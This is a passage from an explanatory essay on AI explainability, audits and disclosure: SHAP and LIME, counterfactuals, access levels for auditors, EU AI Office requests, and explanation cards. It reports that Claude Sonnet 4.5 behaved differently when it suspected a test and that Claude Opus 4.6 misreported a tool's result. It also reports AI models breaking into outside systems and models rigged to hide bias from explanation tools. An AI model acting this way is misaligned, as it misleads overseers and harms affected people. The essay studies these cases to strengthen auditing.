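Selbst and Barocas argue that even a complete and faithful explanation may not show whether a decision was justified. They distinguish models that nobody can understand from models whose rules are clear but make no intuitive sense. One study found that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An employer could easily state and follow a rule based on this, but the rule doesn't show whether hiring by it is sensible or fair. People tend to come up with their own explanation, perhaps that such employees take more initiative, and it may be false.

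Intuition is still useful, as the asthma case shows, but it is a poor guide to patterns that people would never have guessed. Machine learning is valuable partly because it finds such patterns. Selbst and Barocas therefore ask, "Why are these the rules?" To answer, a company would have to document what it was trying to achieve, which alternatives it considered, what constraints it worked under and how its staff use the results.

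A credit model's formula and error rate would not reveal why a lender built it or how the lender uses its predictions. The lender might want to minimise defaults, maximise profit or find good borrowers whom other lenders overlook. One lender might automatically refuse anyone with more than a 50% chance of default, while a credit union might have a loan officer review everyone between 40% and 60%. A predatory lender could use the same accurate predictions to find vulnerable people and charge them more.

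The bank chose its pass mark of 75 because a default costs it three times what a repaid loan earns. Neither the applicant's four-row table nor the error rates available to a regulator include this reason. With a record of how the bank chose the pass mark, the regulator could check the cost estimate and ask whether the bank had considered 70. At 70, the applicant who scores 20 would still be refused, but others might be approved.

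The hospital could ask its supplier similar questions, such as whether "pneumonia" in the training data meant a radiologist's opinion or a laboratory result, and whether the supplier set the alert threshold to catch more cases or to avoid false alarms. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* notes that intellectual property clauses limit the sharing of source code and model architecture, but a supplier could answer both questions without revealing the code or the architecture.

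Orr's warning about decisions that developers document only afterwards applies to these records too. The records also have to reach someone who can use them. *Black Box Medicine and Transparency* (Ordish, Brigden and Hall, 2020) draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that disclosing information helps people decide whom to trust only if it is relevant and accessible to them. The regulator could use fifty pages on how the bank chose its pass mark, but two sentences about the missed payment would help the applicant more.

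## Checking explanations and disclosures against the model

The bank writes both the two sentences about the missed payment for the applicant and the fifty pages for the regulator. The two sentences will help the applicant only if they are true, and the bank has an interest in avoiding appeals and fines. The applicant and the regulator therefore need to know what they can check for themselves.

### Explanations from an interested party

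LIME and SHAP run a model on altered copies of a case, many of which describe people who couldn't exist. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest provider can exploit this with a model that discriminates against real people but behaves differently on the unrealistic copies, so that its explanations look harmless. The researchers built models that judged defendants only by race and loan applicants only by sex. Standard versions of LIME and SHAP didn't flag race or sex as important for any of the test cases.

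The models' bias could still have been detected from their decisions. Comparing the loan model's results by sex would have shown that it treated all men one way and all women the other, whatever SHAP reported.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that a bank can also mislead people without rigging anything. It distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a customer disputing a refusal. People want an explanation so that they can trust a decision or do something about it, and a false explanation helps with neither. But a complex model has no single true explanation, so somebody has to choose among many plausible ones, and in a dispute the choice usually falls to the party with something to lose.

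The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the comparison group and the model. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. When they generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant from one credit model, fewer than half also worked on a second model that had made the same decision. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. In the loan example, a bank that wanted to avoid arguments about its payment records could compare the applicant with other refused applicants, which reduces the missed payment's share to 0.

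The argument is strongest for feature attributions and weaker for counterfactuals. A bank can pick the counterfactual that suits it, but the model determines whether that counterfactual is true, because removing the missed payment either changes the decision or doesn't. Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations are useful where everyone shares the same goal. They expected inherently interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this in an adversarial setting.

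Their last point is that an examiner must be able to run the model to check whether an explanation has anything to do with it. An examiner who can do that can ignore the explanation and test for discrimination directly, using cases they choose. This is good advice for a regulator, but a refused applicant can't run the model and still needs the explanation. Applicants could, however, pool their letters to see whether the bank gave different reasons to people with the same data.

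### What each level of access can settle

Disclosures raise the same problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes several levels of access for outside evaluators. The first row of the table below covers a reader who has only the published document, and the other rows apply the paper's main categories to the loan bank.

| Access | What the outsider can examine | Claims it can settle |
|---|---|---|
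| Document only | The text, other documents and the law | Whether required topics are missing; whether the figures contradict each other |
| Black-box | The model's output for any chosen input | Whether removing the missed payment changes the decision; whether ethnicity alone changes a score |
| White-box | The model's structure, adjustable numbers and internal activity | Whether the published rule is the model's rule |
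| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, logs and internal test results | Where the missed-payment entries came from; how many versions the bank tested |

A reader with only the document could confirm that 75 wrong approvals and 225 wrong refusals among 1,000 applicants give an accuracy of 70%. The three numbers would also pass this check if the bank had invented them to be consistent. Comparing documents can reveal contradictions, such as the two different starting dates OpenAI gave for its training data, but it can't show which date is right.

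Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box access is the minimum an auditor should have. It doesn't expose the company's code or data, and the evidence clearly comes from the system itself. They suggest treating an audit as a statistical test. Suppose a supplier says its pneumonia tool detects 90% of cases, and a hospital tries it on 100 patients who are known to have pneumonia. The hospital starts by presuming that the claim is true. If the tool finds only 80 of the 100, the hospital has good grounds to reject the claim, at least for its own patients, because a tool that really detects 90% would find 80 or fewer only about once in 500 such trials.

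The hospital can run this test because it knows its patients' diagnoses. An auditor of the loan model would also need outside-the-box access to the bank's repayment records. The auditor would need logs of real decisions too, to confirm that the bank uses the same model on customers as it provided for testing. Cen and Alur add that auditors can't establish from queries what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

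Four queries are enough to check the bank's whole table, but nobody can try every input to a language model, and the choice of inputs can determine the result. In *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) tested one small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for stereotypes about Christian and Muslim men and women. When they asked it to continue a story, stereotyped words appeared in more than 5% of outputs for all four groups. When they asked for a personnel memo, no group reached 5%. Two auditors could therefore calculate correctly and still publish opposite verdicts on the same model. An outsider can't check a published fairness score without knowing the prompts, the sampling settings, the scoring method and what the tester did when the model refused to answer. Vladimirova and colleagues propose "Fairness Cards" that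 would report these details.

A model's failure to do something when queried is also weak evidence that it can't, because a better prompt might succeed. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) points out that white-box access allows stronger attacks, closer study of the model's workings and further training to bring out hidden abilities. But even with white-box access, an auditor would need the training data to find the false missed-payment entries. The paper recommends that auditors publish what access they had, so readers can judge how much weight to give an audit that finds no problems.

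Outsiders can rarely check the most advanced models this thoroughly. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that their access is often limited to queries and left to the developer's discretion. Companies often won't promise to keep evaluators' questions out of training, and such training could spoil later tests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a minimum level of access that would include the model's chain of thought, versions trained without the usual refusals, and some facts about the training data. According to the paper, even this would support only basic assurance, partly because evaluators would have so little time.

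Models with published weights are an exception, since anyone can examine their internals, though usually not their training data. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that a company's own staff have the deepest access to its systems, but that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that never appeared in the company's tests.

### The AI Office's first requests

A regulator can demand more than a company chooses to publish. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Office demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and obtain access to it if necessary (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

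The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful ones, received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, described the contents to the news site Euractiv. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission wanted to know:

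- how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It contacted developers that hadn't published the required summary of training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine. Fines for breaching the Act's rules can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

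Virkkunen didn't name the recipients in August. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their models broke into outside organisations' systems. The EU AI Office had first judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

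These requests produce more documents, so the Office still depends on what the companies write. It can go further under Article 92 if an answer looks doubtful. The question about outside evaluators may prove the most useful, because the answers would show how much independent checking the test results in a company's system card received.

### Explanation cards

An explanation card combines the two approaches by attaching a disclosure to each explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* starts from the two assumptions, described earlier, that applicants tend to make about a counterfactual. The paper calls them monotonicity (going beyond the suggested change would also be enough) and stability of the counterfactual (the advice still works if other details change slightly). It adds stability around the input (the same advice would work for similar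 people).

The provider has to find out whether these assumptions are true of its model. To check the stability of the counterfactual, it looks for a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each feature, with the counterfactual x<sub>C</sub> between them, such that:

f(x) ≥ t for every x between l and u

Here f(x) is the model's score and t is the pass mark. The limits form a box around the counterfactual, and everyone in the box gets a loan. For stability around the input, the provider looks for a box around the real applicant, x<sub>0</sub>, in which everyone is refused but would pass after making the same change:

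f(x) < t ≤ f(x + x<sub>C</sub> − x<sub>0</sub>)

The boxes also answer the objection that counterfactuals are uninformative about complex models. A counterfactual without a box describes one imaginary person, and a sufficiently flexible model could treat everyone else in any way. A box covers a range of people, some of whom may actually apply. The paper proves that a counterfactual with either kind of box is informative in the sense discussed earlier, and that one with neither is not. Monotonicity alone isn't enough, because it covers only a line of imaginary people who differ in one feature.

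The paper's example of a loan card uses a decision tree trained on the South German Credit dataset, whose amounts are in Deutschmarks. The tree refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the card advises opening a savings account and putting 100 marks in it. The card then adds:

- The advice holds as long as savings stay above 100 marks and the applicant doesn't open a checking account.
- Housing and other loans make no difference.
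- A change in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, could lead to another refusal.
- The same advice applies to similar applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and savings below 100 marks.

An applicant would be unlikely to guess the warning about the checking account. Someone who followed the advice without it might well open both accounts on the same day and be refused again.

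A provider can read these boxes directly from a decision tree because each branch sets a limit on one feature. The example is convenient, though, since a small tree hardly needs a separate explanation. A provider with a neural network or a large collection of trees would have to find the boxes in some other way.

### The card for SHAP

SHAP needs a more complicated card. In the paper's example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, the SHAP value for age is −0.22. The doctor may assume that similar patients have similar values, and can check this on a chart of SHAP values against age. If the values rise with age, the doctor may also conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for this patient if they were older.

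That conclusion can be wrong. The chart shows only the SHAP value for age, and in a model with interactions, changing the age also changes the SHAP values for other features, such as chest pain during exercise. In one of the paper's examples, the SHAP values for age rise across similar patients, but the prediction for the patient being explained falls with age.

The card therefore begins with a region of similar patients, in this case the range covered by the 50 nearest. It charts their SHAP values and draws a line through them. The program then varies the age of every patient in the region, records how the model's prediction changes, and marks the largest and smallest changes with dotted lines. If the dotted lines are close together, the doctor can read the chart as roughly the effect of age on the prediction, but if they are far apart, the card includes a warning against reading it that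 way.

SHAP values with small enough tolerances are informative even about complex models. If each feature's SHAP value varies by no more than a known tolerance within a region containing a patient, the model's score can vary by no more than the sum of the tolerances. With ten features and a tolerance of 0.01 each, every patient in the region has a score within 0.1 of that patient's.

The second result bounds the error from ignoring interactions between features. Suppose that, for each of the d features, the variance of its SHAP value among patients in the region with the same value of that feature is at most ε on average. Then a model that adds up one curve per feature matches the real model with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features and an ε of 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, which means a typical error of 0.1 or less. So the charts are reliable where features barely interact,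 and the card shows whether that is true near this patient.

Cards like these would have separated the two loan models in the discussion of attribution, which get the same SHAP values for the applicant with both problems:

| What the card would report | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value for low savings | −20 | −20 |
| Effect of going from low to healthy savings | +10 to +50 points | −20 to +60 points |
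| "We would have approved you without the missed payment" | True at any level of savings | True only while savings stay low |

An applicant who received the second model's card would know not to build up savings before reapplying, however strange that advice might seem.

The cards don't make every explanation useful. A box may be so small that nobody could stay inside it, or the dotted lines so far apart that the chart means nothing, and the card can only report this. Each explanation method and use needs its own card design, and the two examples cover tables of data, not images or text. The SHAP card is fairly technical even for a doctor. Nobody has yet tested with users whether the cards prevent misunderstandings. The provider writes the card, so a dishonest bank could exaggerate the size of a box. However, unlike a bare SHAP value, a box can be tested by anyone with black-box access, by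 running the model on several applicants inside it.

### Test scores for an explanation method

In 2025, Lago and colleagues proposed the explainability card, which reports how well an explanation method performed across many cases. It differs from an explanation card, which is written for a particular reader and describes what one explanation supports. A hospital could use an explainability card to decide whether to buy a tool with heat maps, but a doctor couldn't use it to check whether the heat map for today's patient was sound.

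The first half of the card describes the method, its intended use and its known failures. The second half covers four properties, in this order:

1. Consistency: does the explanation stay much the same when the image changes slightly?
2. Plausibility: does it match what an expert would point to?
3. Fidelity: does it match what the model used?
4. Usefulness: does it help people do their work?

Testing in this order saves money, because only the last property needs a study with clinicians, and a method that fails the first three doesn't need that study. Lago and colleagues tested the first three on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion. Ablation CAM's heat maps were more plausible than Eigen CAM's and scored higher on fidelity. Hiding Ablation CAM's hottest area made the model less accurate, while hiding Eigen CAM's had little effect.

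They didn't test usefulness, and the card sets no pass marks, so a hospital would have to decide how much consistency is enough. The trial in which heat maps failed to protect clinicians from a biased model suggests that the missing usefulness score may matter most.

### Interpretability findings in system cards

Ordinary model cards contain neither kind of information. *Model Cards Revisited* found nothing on explainability in ten model cards, five that earlier studies had praised and five for models then popular on Hugging Face. But 21 of the 26 ethics guidelines in the study called for developers to state how and for whom a model produces explanations. The original model card template doesn't include this, which is one likely reason for the difference. None of the guidelines called for developers to report how they had tested the quality of explanations.

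Some system cards now go further. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the experiment described earlier, which gave evidence that the model's suspicion of being tested affected its behaviour, an effect the model's remarks alone couldn't have shown.

The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 used methods that examine the model's internals to investigate particular failures, including the case of the rigged calculation tool. The conversation alone showed that the model had misreported the tool's result, but not why. The internal evidence gave developers a specific fault to look for, which a failure rate would not have done.

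Anthropic chose which cases to investigate and which to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments without access to the model's internals. These findings help readers interpret the rest of the card, but readers have to trust the company for both.
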